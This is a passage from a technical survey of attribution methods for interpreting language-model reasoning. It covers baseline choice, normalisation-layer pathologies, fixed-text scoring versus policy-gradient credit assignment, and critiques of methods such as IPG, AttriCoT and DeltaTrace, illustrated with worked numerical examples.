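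All the circuit tests in these studies score a single next token, such as a verb form, a name, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list free-form text among the settings they have not yet covered. In the lemon-tree problem, any of these methods could be applied where the model chooses between ">" and "≥". The scores would divide up its preference for one symbol over the other, but they would not depend on anything the model writes afterwards.

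## Choosing the baseline activation

An attribution score compares a unit's actual activation with a baseline activation, so changing the baseline changes what the score measures. In the lemon-tree problem, suppose a neuron has activation 3 at the token where the model chooses between ">" and "≥", and that the logit of ">" rises linearly, by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in the activation. The score is then 0.2 × (3 − baseline). The table gives the score for five common baselines, using invented activations.

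| Baseline | Value | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.60 | The effect of the whole activation |
| Mean over a dataset | 2.8 | 0.04 | The effect of departing from the usual level |
| Activation on a matched prompt | 1 | 0.40 | The effect of what differs between two prompts |
| One draw of random noise | −1.5 | 0.90 | The effect of departing from an arbitrary value |
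| Many activations from the dataset, with the scores averaged | 2.8 on average | 0.04 | The effect compared with a typical input |

The matched prompt might ask when Carlos will have recovered his costs, which makes 12 the right answer and "≥" the right symbol. These scores are all correct. The neuron adds 0.6 to the logit. It would add nearly all of that on other mathematics problems too, and 0.4 of it depends on how the question is worded.

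A unit whose activation equals its baseline gets a score of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of 0 gets a score of zero, although that level is fatal. Likewise, when an image classifier's baseline is a black image, black pixels get no credit, even if the picture shows a blackbird, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

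Sturmfels and colleagues also tried a baseline that gives each pixel the allowed value furthest from its actual one. Every pixel then differs from its baseline, but the baseline image contains a lot of information about the original, so it no longer represents the absence of information.

### Zero and the mean

Zero is the usual baseline when no natural comparison is available. Dai and colleagues used it for knowledge neurons. It is also the default in integrated policy gradient (IPG), which averages policy gradients along a path of activations to score each unit's contribution to the final outcome. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt the zero baseline from Dai and colleagues in *Interpreting and Controlling LLM Reasoning through Integrated Policy Gradient*, another version of *From Outcome to Representation*.

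Zero means different things for different units. An MLP neuron with activation zero adds nothing to the residual stream, and a dictionary feature with activation zero is absent from the reconstruction. For a coordinate of the residual stream, which is what IPG scores as a "neuron", zero has no such meaning. Li and Subramani set components to zero in their main tests, but they note that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and they repeated the tests with mean activations.

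Setting a component to zero can also do damage that has little to do with its role in the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) attributes this to the shared residual stream. Later components read from it, so removing even an irrelevant component's output can put them in states that never normally occur. In the paper's experiments, circuits needed more components to perform well when everything outside them was set to zero rather than to its mean.

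The mean keeps the network closer to its usual states, but it removes less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing an activation with its mean deletes only information that varies across the dataset, so the score depends on which dataset is used. If the neuron in the table averages 2.8 on mathematics problems and 0.1 on ordinary web text, its score is 0.04 with the mathematics mean and 0.58 with the web-text mean. The mathematics mean is better for explaining why the model got this problem right and others wrong, while the web-text mean is better for finding neurons that matter for mathematics in general.

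The mean may also be a value that the unit never takes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on nine tokens and 10 on a tenth, and the output is min(activation, 1). The mean activation is 1, which already gives the maximum output, so the neuron's score on the tenth token is zero with the mean as baseline. Yet setting the neuron to 0 there would remove the whole output. If we instead use each of the ten actual values as the baseline and average the scores, the nine zeros each give 1 and the 10 gives 0, so the average is 0.9.

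### Matched prompts, and doing without them

With a matched prompt as the baseline, everything the two prompts share cancels out, so this is the most precise of these choices when a suitable second prompt exists. Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that there often isn't one, because the two prompts must usually agree token by token except in a few places, and each new task needs its own way of removing the relevant information while keeping the rest. For some behaviours, suitable pairs may be impossible to write.

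Long generated answers make the baseline even harder to choose. If we change the lemon-tree question, the model writes a different solution of a different length. The 150th token of one solution has no counterpart in the other, so no activation is an obvious baseline for it.

Arora and colleagues searched for agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B with and without paired sentences. They first used 300 pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", with each neuron's activation on the second sentence as its baseline. They then repeated the search with only the first sentence of each pair and a baseline of zero. They evaluated both sets of circuits on held-out sentences by setting all units outside the circuit to their mean activations.

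The main findings were the same. MLP activations still gave considerably smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This is good evidence that neither comparison depends on pairing, but it doesn't show that the two baselines select the same neurons.

The baseline may matter little on this task. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on plural subjects and 2 on singular ones, and raising it by 1 adds 0.5 to the preference for "are" over "is". The output being explained is the preference for the correct verb, so the slope is +0.5 on plural sentences and −0.5 on singular ones. A baseline of zero gives scores of +1.5 and −1.0, which average 0.25. Paired baselines give (3 − 2) × 0.5 and (2 − 3) × (−0.5), which both equal 0.5, twice the zero-baseline average.

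When the response is linear and the data contain as many singular as plural subjects, the average score with a baseline of zero is half the paired average, so both averages rank neurons identically. The constant part of each activation cancels because it helps on one kind of sentence and hurts equally on the other. An outcome such as "the final answer is correct" lacks this symmetry. A neuron that is necessary for every solution and equally active in all of them gets full credit with a baseline of zero but none with the mean.

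A researcher can also find units with one baseline and test them with others. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons with the unpaired version of RelP, in which the baseline is zero. In one test, they then set the selected neurons to their mean activations and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb disappeared. In another, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from the matched sentence and measured how far the preference moved towards that sentence's verb. The neurons had to account for at least 50% of the effect on both tests, so a list that passed is unlikely to depend on peculiarities of the zero baseline.

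### Random noise and averages over many baselines

A random-noise baseline has no fixed value for a unit to match, but in any one draw some units will happen to be close to their baselines and get almost no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest drawing many baselines and averaging the scores. They describe a version by Erion and colleagues, called expected gradients, in which each step draws a new baseline and a random point on the path from that baseline to the input. A hundred gradients can therefore cover a hundred baselines, though with only one point on each path.

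Lundstrom and colleagues show that the usual axioms have counterparts for these averages. Under the counterpart of completeness, for example, the scores add up to the output at the actual point minus the average output over the baselines.

The next choice is which distribution to draw baselines from. In a linear model, only the distribution's mean matters. Averaging over noise centred on zero gives the same scores as a zero baseline, and averaging over activations from a dataset gives the same scores as using their mean. In a nonlinear model, the distribution also determines which states the network passes through. Baselines taken from real inputs at least start each path in a state the network actually produces, whereas independent noise in every coordinate lacks the relationships between activations that the lower layers normally create.

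### Removing information without adding any

Li and Janson separate two ways in which replacing an activation can damage a model. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need, while spoofing adds false information. A spoofing value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how important the component is.

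Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage on the task, which they find by gradient descent. No constant carries information about the input, so they all delete the same amount. Any extra damage from using zero or the mean must therefore come from spoofing. Replacing the activation with its value on a randomly chosen prompt can't do better on average, because the average damage over many constants is never less than the damage from the best one.

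The table compares replacement values for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, on sentences about Mary and John like those used to test RelP. Damage means how far the model's predictions move from its original ones. The middle column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, in which other names replace Mary and John.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of this method's damage |
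|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Activation on a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Mean over matched prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

On this argument, when the median head or block is set to zero, almost 90% of the damage comes from the choice of zero as the replacement value. When it is set to its mean, about two thirds of the damage comes from the choice of the mean. The effect may well be smaller for a single neuron, since these components are whole vectors. But a path that moves an entire layer from zero to its actual activations starts from a state at least as artificial as the one created by setting a single component to zero.

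Li and Janson designed the optimal constant for ablation, but it could also serve as the baseline of a path. Finding it requires an optimisation for each component. If a unit has the same activation on every example of a task, the optimal constant, like the mean, equals that activation, so the measured damage is zero however much the model's performance depends on the unit.

### A path from zero into a normalisation layer

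Before each block, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length. A baseline of zero causes trouble here, as we can see with a stream of only two coordinates. Let the output be the first coordinate after rescaling:

F(h) = h₁/|h|, where |h| = √(h₁² + h₂²)

At h = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradient is h₂²/|h|³ = 0.128 with respect to h₁, and −h₁h₂/|h|³ = −0.096 with respect to h₂. Multiplying by the activations gives 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384.

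Now shrink the vector to αh on the way to zero. The output stays at 0.6, because rescaling cancels the factor α. The gradient, however, grows as 1/α, since a small push turns a short vector further than a long one. With m equal steps and the gradient taken at the far end of each, the scores are

±0.384 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

| Steps | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
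| 10 | 1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.99 | −1.99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.87 | −2.87 | 0 |

The scores do not converge, because the sum in brackets grows without limit. Yet they always add up to zero, which is the change in output between any two points on the path. The output is undefined at the baseline.

Real normalisation layers avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant under the square root. If we add 0.000001 in the example, the output is 0 at the baseline and the integral is finite. The exact scores are about 3.75 and −3.15, which add up to 0.6. But 98% of the output's rise happens in the first thousandth of the path, and evenly spaced steps miss nearly all of it. Ten steps still give scores of ±1.12, and even 1,000 steps give a total of only about 0.03. The scores are therefore well defined but still hard to compute, although the error can now be detected because the total falls short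 of 0.6. The exact scores also depend on the constant, which the model's designers chose for numerical safety. Increasing it tenfold changes them to about 3.31 and −2.71.

These inflated scores don't necessarily change the ranking of coordinates. If the whole output depends only on the vector's direction, as it does here, every coordinate's score grows by the same factor. A single gradient at the actual activations would then give the same ranking with less computation.

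The number of steps can change the ranking when some credit passes through the normalisation and some goes around it. Suppose the example has a third coordinate, h₃ = 1, which is added directly to the output, so that F = h₁/√(h₁² + h₂²) + h₃. Then h₃ scores 1 with any number of steps, while h₁ scores 0.88 with five steps, ranking below h₃, and 1.12 with ten, ranking above it. In a transformer, the residual stream both enters each block's normalisation and continues past the block, so most layers have routes of both kinds. Comparing rankings at 10 and 100 steps would show whether this matters in practice.

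In the same calculation with ten steps, the point where the vector has a tenth of its actual length supplies 34% of each score, and the three points nearest zero supply 63%. If a whole layer's stream shrinks to a tenth of its length, the next block still receives an input of normal length and adds an output of roughly normal size. That output then dominates the stream, although it would usually be a modest addition.

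IPG's neuron scores fit this description because IPG moves a whole residual-stream vector from zero in ten steps and takes the gradient at the end of each step. MLP neurons are much less susceptible to the problem, since setting all of a layer's neurons to zero leaves the rest of the stream in place. Dictionary features are also much less susceptible if the program keeps the constant vector and the error term. A matched baseline also avoids the problem in the example. If the path starts at (4, 3), where the output is 0.8, both coordinates score about −0.10 with either ten steps or a thousand.

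### The baseline test for IPG

Li and colleagues tested three baselines on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. For each baseline, they used the resulting IPG scores to select neurons, then measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K after amplifying those neurons' activations (multiplying them by a factor above 1) or suppressing them (setting them to zero). The unmodified model answers 82.41% of the questions correctly.

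| Baseline used for the scores | Zero | Mean hidden state | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after amplification | 84.60% | 84.45% | 84.00% |
| Accuracy after suppression | 10.69% | 21.15% | 78.16% |

These figures come from the paper's table. In the text, Li and colleagues swap the baselines for the first two amplification figures. The table is probably right, because their main results, which use a baseline of zero, include almost the same pair of numbers (84.61% and 10.69%).

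The amplification results are too close together to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that IPG is highly robust to the choice of baseline as long as the baseline is reasonable. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the results for the zero and mean baselines differ by two questions, and those for the zero and noise baselines by eight. Differences this small could easily reverse on another set of questions. If amplification can't distinguish a sensible baseline from one that Li and colleagues included as uninformative, it also can't show that two sensible baselines are equally good.

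Amplification probably separates the baselines so little for two reasons. First, the model already solves most of the problems, so only 232 wrong answers remain to be corrected. Second, a moderate increase keeps each neuron near its actual activation, where its effect depends mainly on the local slope, which is the same regardless of which baseline produced the score.

Suppression moves the neurons much further, to zero, and can turn more than a thousand right answers into wrong ones, so it can reveal much larger differences between the lists. But it favours the zero baseline. Suppose one neuron has activation 5 on every problem, another has activation 2 on this problem and 0 on average, and the output rises by 1 per unit of either activation. Their scores are 5 and 2 with a baseline of zero, but 0 and 2 with a baseline of the mean. Setting each neuron to zero would lower the output by 5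 and 2 respectively, which matches the first scores, while setting each to its mean would lower it by 0 and 2, which matches the second. Li and colleagues set neurons to zero but did not test setting them to their means.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about tests that delete pixels from images. For a linear model, integrated gradients and gradient times input are optimal when the test replaces pixels with zero. When the test adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient is optimal, because the change in output depends on a pixel's weight and not on its value. In experiments with more than 15 attribution methods and 2,000 images, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement value.

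They also found a trade-off similar to the one between zero and the mean. Replacement values that removed more information also produced images less like the training images. The classifier still assigned a high probability to a particular object in many of the supposedly empty images.

Suppressing the neurons selected with a noise baseline left accuracy at 78.16%, only slightly below the 79.15% left by suppressing random neurons in the main experiments. This may be because the noise distorts the ranking. If n is the noise value, a neuron's score contains the factor h − n instead of h, so a neuron with a small activation and a steep slope can rank high by chance. Fresh noise at every token would largely average out over many long answers, but a single draw reused throughout would not.

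Even the large gaps under suppression should be interpreted with caution. In a separate table, Li and colleagues vary the number of suppressed neurons. Suppressing the top 50 reduces accuracy to 10.69%, but accuracy stays at 82.18% with the top 40 suppressed and 81.20% with the top 60. If adding or removing ten neurons can change accuracy by about 70 percentage points, two baselines could produce very different accuracies from nearly identical lists. Li and colleagues could settle whether this happened by reporting how many neurons the three lists share, and by also setting the neurons in each list to their mean activations.

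## Why a score for one token does not reach the final outcome

Suppose a neuron in layer 20 has an activation of 3 at the 150th token of a 300-token solution. That activation can influence the final answer by two routes.

On the attention route, higher layers take the activation as input, and attention carries their outputs to later token positions. Every step is differentiable, so a single backward pass gives the gradient of the 300th token's log-probability with respect to the activation at the 150th token.

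On the token route, the activation changes the probabilities for the 150th token, the program picks a token, and every later computation uses text that contains it. Because the pick is discrete, a tiny increase in the activation either leaves the token the same or switches it to another, so the gradient of the choice is zero wherever it exists. Marking the answer right or wrong is also discrete.

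How much each route matters depends on the layer. After the last attention layer, only the token route remains. A change there can alter the next token, and through it the rest of the solution, but the gradient of every later token's log-probability with respect to activations there is exactly zero.

### Holding the text fixed

The usual workaround is to feed an existing text back into the model and explain its log-probability. The program no longer picks any tokens, so the whole computation is differentiable. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the probability of a given output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a word of the prompt by comparing a given response's log-probability with and without that word. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026)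 measures how much each successive step in an AI agent's record raises the log-probability of a chosen behaviour.

A model that writes only two tokens is enough to show what this leaves out. The first token is either a good step or a bad one, and a hidden unit h sets the probability of the good step to σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). The second token is the answer, which is right with probability 0.9 after a good step and 0.2 after a bad one. The average outcome is therefore

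V(h) = 0.9 × σ(h) + 0.2 × (1 − σ(h)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × σ(h)

When the activation h is at its baseline of 0, the good step has probability 0.5 and the model is right 55.0% of the time. At its actual value of 2, the good step has probability 0.881 and the model is right 81.7% of the time. Since only h changed, it should be credited with the whole increase in accuracy, 26.7 percentage points.

The table shows what h gets from fixed-text scoring, which computes the change in log-probability as h moves from 0 to 2.

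| First step | Answer | Probability at h = 2 | Score of h for the answer | Score of h for the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 0.793 | 0 | +0.566 |
| Good | Wrong | 0.088 | 0 | +0.566 |
| Bad | Right | 0.024 | 0 | −1.434 |
| Bad | Wrong | 0.095 | 0 | −1.434 |

Scoring the answer assigns h no credit in any of the four cases, because once the first step is written, the probability of a right answer is 0.9 or 0.2 regardless of the value of h.

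Scoring the whole text gives h the same credit for making that text likely whether the answer is right or wrong. The score averages 0.328 over texts the model writes at h = 2. This average measures only how far h has moved the probabilities of the first step. A second unit that raised the chance of the bad step by the same amount would also average 0.328, although it would lower accuracy from 55.0% to 28.3%.

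In a real transformer h would usually have some effect through attention as well. To separate the two effects, write P(a) for the probability of first step a, and Q(a) for the average outcome after it. Both may depend on h, and the product rule gives

V′(h) = Σ P′(a) × Q(a) + Σ P(a) × Q′(a)

with both sums running over the possible first steps. The first sum is the token route, in which h changes which step the model takes. The second is the attention route, in which h changes how well the model continues from a given step. Scoring the answer with the text fixed captures only the second.

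Suppose h also helps the model use a good step, so that the chance of a right answer after one is 0.8 when h is 0 and 0.9 when h is 2. Accuracy then rises from 0.500 to 0.817, a gain of 0.317. With the first step fixed, h adds 0.1 to the probability of a right answer after a good step and nothing after a bad one. The average over the texts written at h = 2 is 0.088, or 28% of the true effect. In longer solutions, holding the text fixed can miss part of the effect at every token, because h may also affect the answer by changing any of the tokens in between.

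In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine some of six given numbers to reach a target, backing up from dead ends. They then optimised vectors, added to the model's activations, to make a valid final answer more likely. Gradients could reach the vectors only through the attention route. The vectors did not consistently improve the model's reasoning when it generated its own solutions. The missing token route may be the reason, or perhaps no single added vector improves reasoning in this model.

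### Following influence through the written text

Even within a fixed text, scoring the prompt directly against the answer can miss most of the prompt's influence, which may pass through intermediate steps. In the lemon-tree solution, the $1.50 price affects the final number mainly through the line that calculates the yearly profit. Several recent methods trace such indirect effects, but they score tokens or sentences rather than hidden units.

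*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that divides the credit for a chosen part of the output, such as the last sentence, among the sentences of the prompt. CAGE first uses an existing attribution method to score every earlier sentence for its influence on each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each generated sentence's incoming scores add up to 1. For each prompt sentence, it then multiplies the scores along every path to the chosen output and adds up the products.

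For example, suppose an answer depends 0.4 on prompt sentence A and 0.6 on an intermediate line. That line depends 0.1 on A and 0.9 on prompt sentence B. Direct scoring gives 0.4 to A and nothing to B. CAGE gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 to A and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to B.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They counted how many of the relevant sentences received credit within 50% of an equal share. Across four models and five underlying attribution methods, CAGE raised this figure by 40% on average. The gain was about 90% when the scores came from deleting sentences, but only about 4% when they came from integrated gradients.

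The scaling also prevents a sentence that made the answer less likely from receiving a negative score, and it makes the credit add up to 1 even if the output hardly depended on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing these rules made the results substantially worse, because signed scores become unstable when multiplied along long paths.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that explains each step of a given solution by the steps before it. AttriCoT deletes one step at a time, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and runs the model on the result to measure how the average log-probability of the tokens in each later step changes. A linear regression then turns these changes into a score for each pair of steps. One run per deleted step is enough, because each run measures the effect on all later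 steps.

If we delete the line of the lemon-tree solution that contains ">" but leave the later text in place, a later line may still read "so he is ahead after 13 years", and the model can copy its answer from there. The deleted line then has little measured effect on the answer, even if the model would never have reached 13 without it. Its influence would appear only in its scores for the lines that came next. Wei and colleagues distinguish effects inside the model, effects on the distribution of possible continuations, and effects within one given text. They chose to study the last because generating new continuations takes far more computation.

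The AttriCoT paper ranks the steps by score, deletes the top-ranked ones, and measures how far the log-probability of a later step falls. On GSM8K it reports results 15–30% better than Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences. However, against the stronger of the two versions of Thought Anchors in the paper's table, the gains are 18%, 19%, 12% and 3% for the four models. The test also favours AttriCoT because it measures the same log-probability that AttriCoT fits, whereas Thought Anchors measures changes in the whole distribution over tokens.

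*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the log-probability of a whole stored response, including both the reasoning and the answer. The method runs the model on the original prompt and again with chosen prompt words masked, keeping the response tokens the same. A backward pass then divides the difference in log-probability among the masked words. At each operation, it replaces the derivative with the slope of the straight line between the two runs, so the signed scores add up exactly to the difference without any integration. When both factors of a product change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, so its scores, like RelP's, can depend on how the network groups its multiplications.

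Liang and colleagues masked words in order of score and measured how quickly the response's log-probability fell. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, its area under the curve was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for the best rival (lower is better). These results are strong evidence about which words in a problem support a particular response. But if the response is wrong, the high-scoring words are the ones that made the wrong response likely.

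### Spreading the outcome over the steps

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "attribution" for identifying what contributed to a trajectory, and uses "credit assignment" for identifying what contributed to its reward. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on credit assignment for decades, because a player who wins or loses a game at move 200 needs to know which moves were responsible.

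*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), an early method that borrowed from attribution, trained a recurrent network to predict the final reward from the sequence of states and actions. Each step's credit is the change in the prediction when that step is added to the input. In the two-token example with h = 2, a perfect predictor would start at 0.817, the average outcome. A good step would raise the prediction to 0.9 and so receive 0.083, and a right answer would then receive the remaining 0.1. A bad step would receive −0.617, even in the rare case where the answer turned out right.

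Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered three ways to divide up the predicted reward, including integrated gradients. They preferred differences between predictions because the other two let later events affect the credit for an earlier step, which makes that credit noisy. They also warn that any method that explains a predictor can fail to credit the actions that produced the reward, because the last state of a game may contain the score so far and a network can predict the reward from that state alone. To avoid this, they feed the network the changes from one step to the next instead of the full states. Adding RUDDER to a standard learning algorithm sped up learning in 32 of 52 Atari games and raised the final score in 29. The advantage was small overall and largest in games with long delays between action and reward.

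For language models, Ielanskyi and colleagues replace the recurrent network with the model itself. After each segment of a solution, they compute the probability the model assigns to the reference answer and a reference solution, and credit the segment with the increase. This requires no further generation, but it can undervalue a segment that leads towards a valid solution unlike the reference.

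*SPRM* (2026) returns to integrated gradients. It trains a recurrent network on 220,000 mathematics solutions to predict success from the language model's final-layer activations. It then integrates that network's gradient from an all-zero baseline in 64 steps and adds up the scores within each reasoning step. The network's prediction is a differentiable stand-in for the outcome, but the scores explain the prediction rather than the outcome itself. An activation can be a sign of success without contributing to it. In the puzzle model of Nwadike and colleagues, simple linear classifiers could tell from the activations whether the final answer would be correct. Late in the solution, they ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. However, adding the classifiers' directions to the activations did not consistently improve the model's reasoning.

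### The average outcome has a gradient

No predictor is necessary, because the average outcome is a smooth function of the activation even though each single outcome jumps. In the two-token example, V(h) = 0.2 + 0.7 × σ(h) is a smooth curve. For longer texts, let τ stand for a trajectory, p(τ; h) for its probability and R(τ) for its outcome. Then

V(h) = Σ p(τ; h) × R(τ)

where the sum runs over every text the model could write. The outcome of a given text is a fixed number, so only the probabilities depend on h, and

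V′(h) = Σ p′(τ; h) × R(τ)

There are far too many texts to add up. But the derivative of log p is p′/p, so we can replace p′ with p × (log p)′:

V′(h) = Σ p(τ; h) × (log p(τ; h))′ × R(τ)

This is an average over texts weighted by their probabilities. We can estimate it by sampling texts from the model, multiplying the gradient of each text's log-probability by that text's outcome, and averaging the results. The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one backward pass per text gives the gradients for all hidden units.

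The result is the score-function identity, or log-derivative trick. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, note that several fields discovered it independently and that it is also known as the likelihood ratio estimator and REINFORCE. The probabilities must vary smoothly with h, but the outcome need not, so it can be a right-or-wrong mark, the length of the answer or a person's rating. In reinforcement learning, the estimate is called a policy gradient and is usually taken with respect to a model's weights. Li and colleagues take it with respect to hidden activations, and IPG starts from this gradient.

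We can check the identity at h = 2. The gradient of the text's log-probability is 1 − σ(2) = 0.1192 after a good step and −σ(2) = −0.8808 after a bad one. Wrong answers have outcome 0 and drop out, which leaves

0.7927 × 0.1192 − 0.0238 × 0.8808 = 0.0945 − 0.0210 = 0.0735

The slope of V at h = 2 is 0.7 × 0.8808 × 0.1192, which is also 0.0735.

Whole-text scoring uses the same gradients, but weights every text by 1 instead of by its outcome. These gradients, which measure a unit's local effect on the log-probability of each text, average to exactly zero over the texts the model writes. This follows from the identity with R(τ) = 1, because the average outcome is then 1 for every h and its slope is 0. All the information about the outcome therefore comes from weighting each text by its outcome.

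Differentiating each run separately and averaging the gradients would not work. Suppose the program picks the first step by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and writing the good step if the number is below σ(h). For any draw, a tiny change in h almost never changes the step, so the gradient is 0, and so is the average over many draws. Schulman and colleagues explain that the average of the gradients can replace the gradient of the average only if the outcome is continuous in h for every draw.

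When the condition holds, differentiating through the run usually gives a less noisy estimate than the score-function identity. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text in continuous steps with added Gaussian noise, so gradients can pass through the whole process. In these models, the score-function estimate was hard to distinguish from pure noise even with 2,048 generated texts. In ordinary language models, each random choice is a token that may affect the outcome, so the score-function estimate contains more signal.

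### Subtracting the average

Because the weight-1 average is zero, we can subtract any constant b from the outcome without changing the expected result:

V′(h) = average of (log p(τ; h))′ × (R(τ) − b)

The baseline b is usually the average outcome for the same prompt, which makes R − b the advantage. On an easy problem, a right answer then has a small positive weight and a wrong answer has a large negative one.

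Subtracting the average outcome is meant to reduce noise. At h = 0, where the average is 0.55, it cuts the variance of a single text's estimate from 0.107 to 0.031, so the same precision takes less than a third as many texts. Schulman and colleagues write that this choice generally reduces the variance substantially, but at h = 2 subtracting the average of 0.817 raises it from 0.024 to 0.046. Bad steps are rare at h = 2, but their gradient is seven times as large as that of good steps, and they usually lead to a wrong answer. Texts with a bad step and a wrong answer contribute nothing without the subtraction, but with it these few texts contribute very large values. Schulman and colleagues give a formula for the best constant to subtract, which weights each outcome by the square of its gradient. At h = 2 this constant is 0.283, and subtracting it gives a variance of 0.016.

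The constant can differ between tokens and may depend on anything the token does not influence, including all the text before it.

When developers train language models this way, they commonly multiply the gradients of all tokens in a text by the same advantage, as *ARCA* (2026) describes. Training on a correct solution then strengthens a pointless remark in it as much as the decisive line. These errors cancel over many texts, but a single text gives little evidence of which of its tokens mattered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore notes that the method does not fully solve token-level credit. The noise also grows with length. According to Schulman and colleagues, it is often proportional to the number of random choices, which is 300 for a 300-token answer.

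A more precise weight for a token is the average outcome after choosing it minus the average outcome before the choice. In the example, this gives 0.083 for a good step and −0.617 for a bad one, the same values as a perfect predictor in RUDDER. Liang and colleagues prove that comparing the chosen token with alternatives drawn from the model's own probabilities gives the same weight, if the model continues in the same way afterwards. They propose this weight as a target for future attribution methods, but DeltaTrace does not compute it because that would require new continuations.

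### A rule for networks with random choices

In a real model both routes operate together, and some paths from a unit to the outcome pass through many random choices. Schulman and colleagues derive a rule for any such network. They draw it as a graph without loops, whose nodes are either ordinary computations or random draws, and mark some of the computed nodes as outcomes. The gradient of the average total outcome with respect to h is then

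average of [ Σ (log p(w))′ × R_w + Σ c′ ]

The first sum runs over every random draw w that h can affect without another random draw in between. Each term is weighted by R_w, the total of all outcomes that w can influence. The second sum runs over every outcome c that h can affect with no random draw in between, and c′ is the usual gradient.

The activation at the 150th token affects the draw of that token through the layers above, and the draws of tokens 151 to 300 through attention. It can't affect the first 149 tokens, so the first sum has 151 terms. No gradient passes through the chosen tokens. Their consequences enter the formula through R_w, the mark on the finished solution.

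If a checker marks the text, the second sum is empty, because the activation affects the mark only through the chosen tokens. The sum is not empty if the outcome is a probability computed by the model, such as the reference answer's probability in Ielanskyi and colleagues' method. The activation can then change the outcome through attention even when the text is held fixed, and fixed-text scoring would measure exactly c′.

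The rule gives the slope of the average outcome at the actual activation, which can mislead like any other single gradient. In the two-token example, multiplying the slope of 0.0735 by the change in h from 0 to 2 gives 0.147, but the true effect is 0.267. The policy gradient at h = 2 underestimates the effect because σ(h) has begun to flatten there.

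## Combining path integration with policy gradients

Averaging the policy gradient over several points between the baseline and the actual activation, as in integrated gradients, can reduce this underestimate. In the two-token example, ten evenly spaced points with the far-end rule give 0.256, and more points bring the score closer to the true effect of 0.267. These figures assume that the model writes new texts at every point on the path. Reusing old texts can give quite a different score.

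### Two proposals of early 2026

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher formerly at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, made one such proposal in *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, an Alignment Forum post that was online by 7 February 2026. Li and colleagues had submitted the first version of their IPG paper on 3 February, and neither text refers to the other.

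The post is about finding circuits. Each edge j between two components gets a dial zⱼ, and the edge carries the value

zⱼ × (value on the clean prompt) + (1 − zⱼ) × (value on a corrupted prompt)

All the dials turn together from 0 to 1, and an edge's score is the average gradient of the expected outcome with respect to its dial. Garriga-Alonso presents this as a version of EAP-IG, but it mixes values inside the network, whereas Hanna and colleagues mix the token vectors of two prompts. Because the dials cover every layer, the exact scores of all the edges add up to the total change in the expected outcome.

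The altered model writes the text itself. The program corrupts the prompt, runs the mixture, samples a token, corrupts that token, and continues. The clean and corrupted sequences therefore stay aligned token by token, whereas two separately written solutions have no matching positions. However, the post doesn't explain how to corrupt a word such as "therefore" that the model has just written.

The derivation also has a small gap. It allows the outcome to depend on the altered model's probabilities as well as on the text, but the post's formula omits the second sum that the rule of Schulman and colleagues then includes for the direct effect on the outcome. Leaving it out makes no difference when a checker marks only the finished text.

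Garriga-Alonso had not implemented the method. Fast software for generating text can't mix clean and corrupted runs, and the more flexible alternative becomes much slower as the text gets longer. In the comments, one reader worries that small changes can have such large effects in long chains of reasoning that gradients will approximate them poorly. The person replying concedes this and suggests that generating many answers with and without a neuron may be less noisy.

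IPG scores the units of one layer, which are either coordinates of the residual stream or SAE features. It moves them from zero to their actual activations, so it needs no corrupted prompt. Li and colleagues have tested it on several models.

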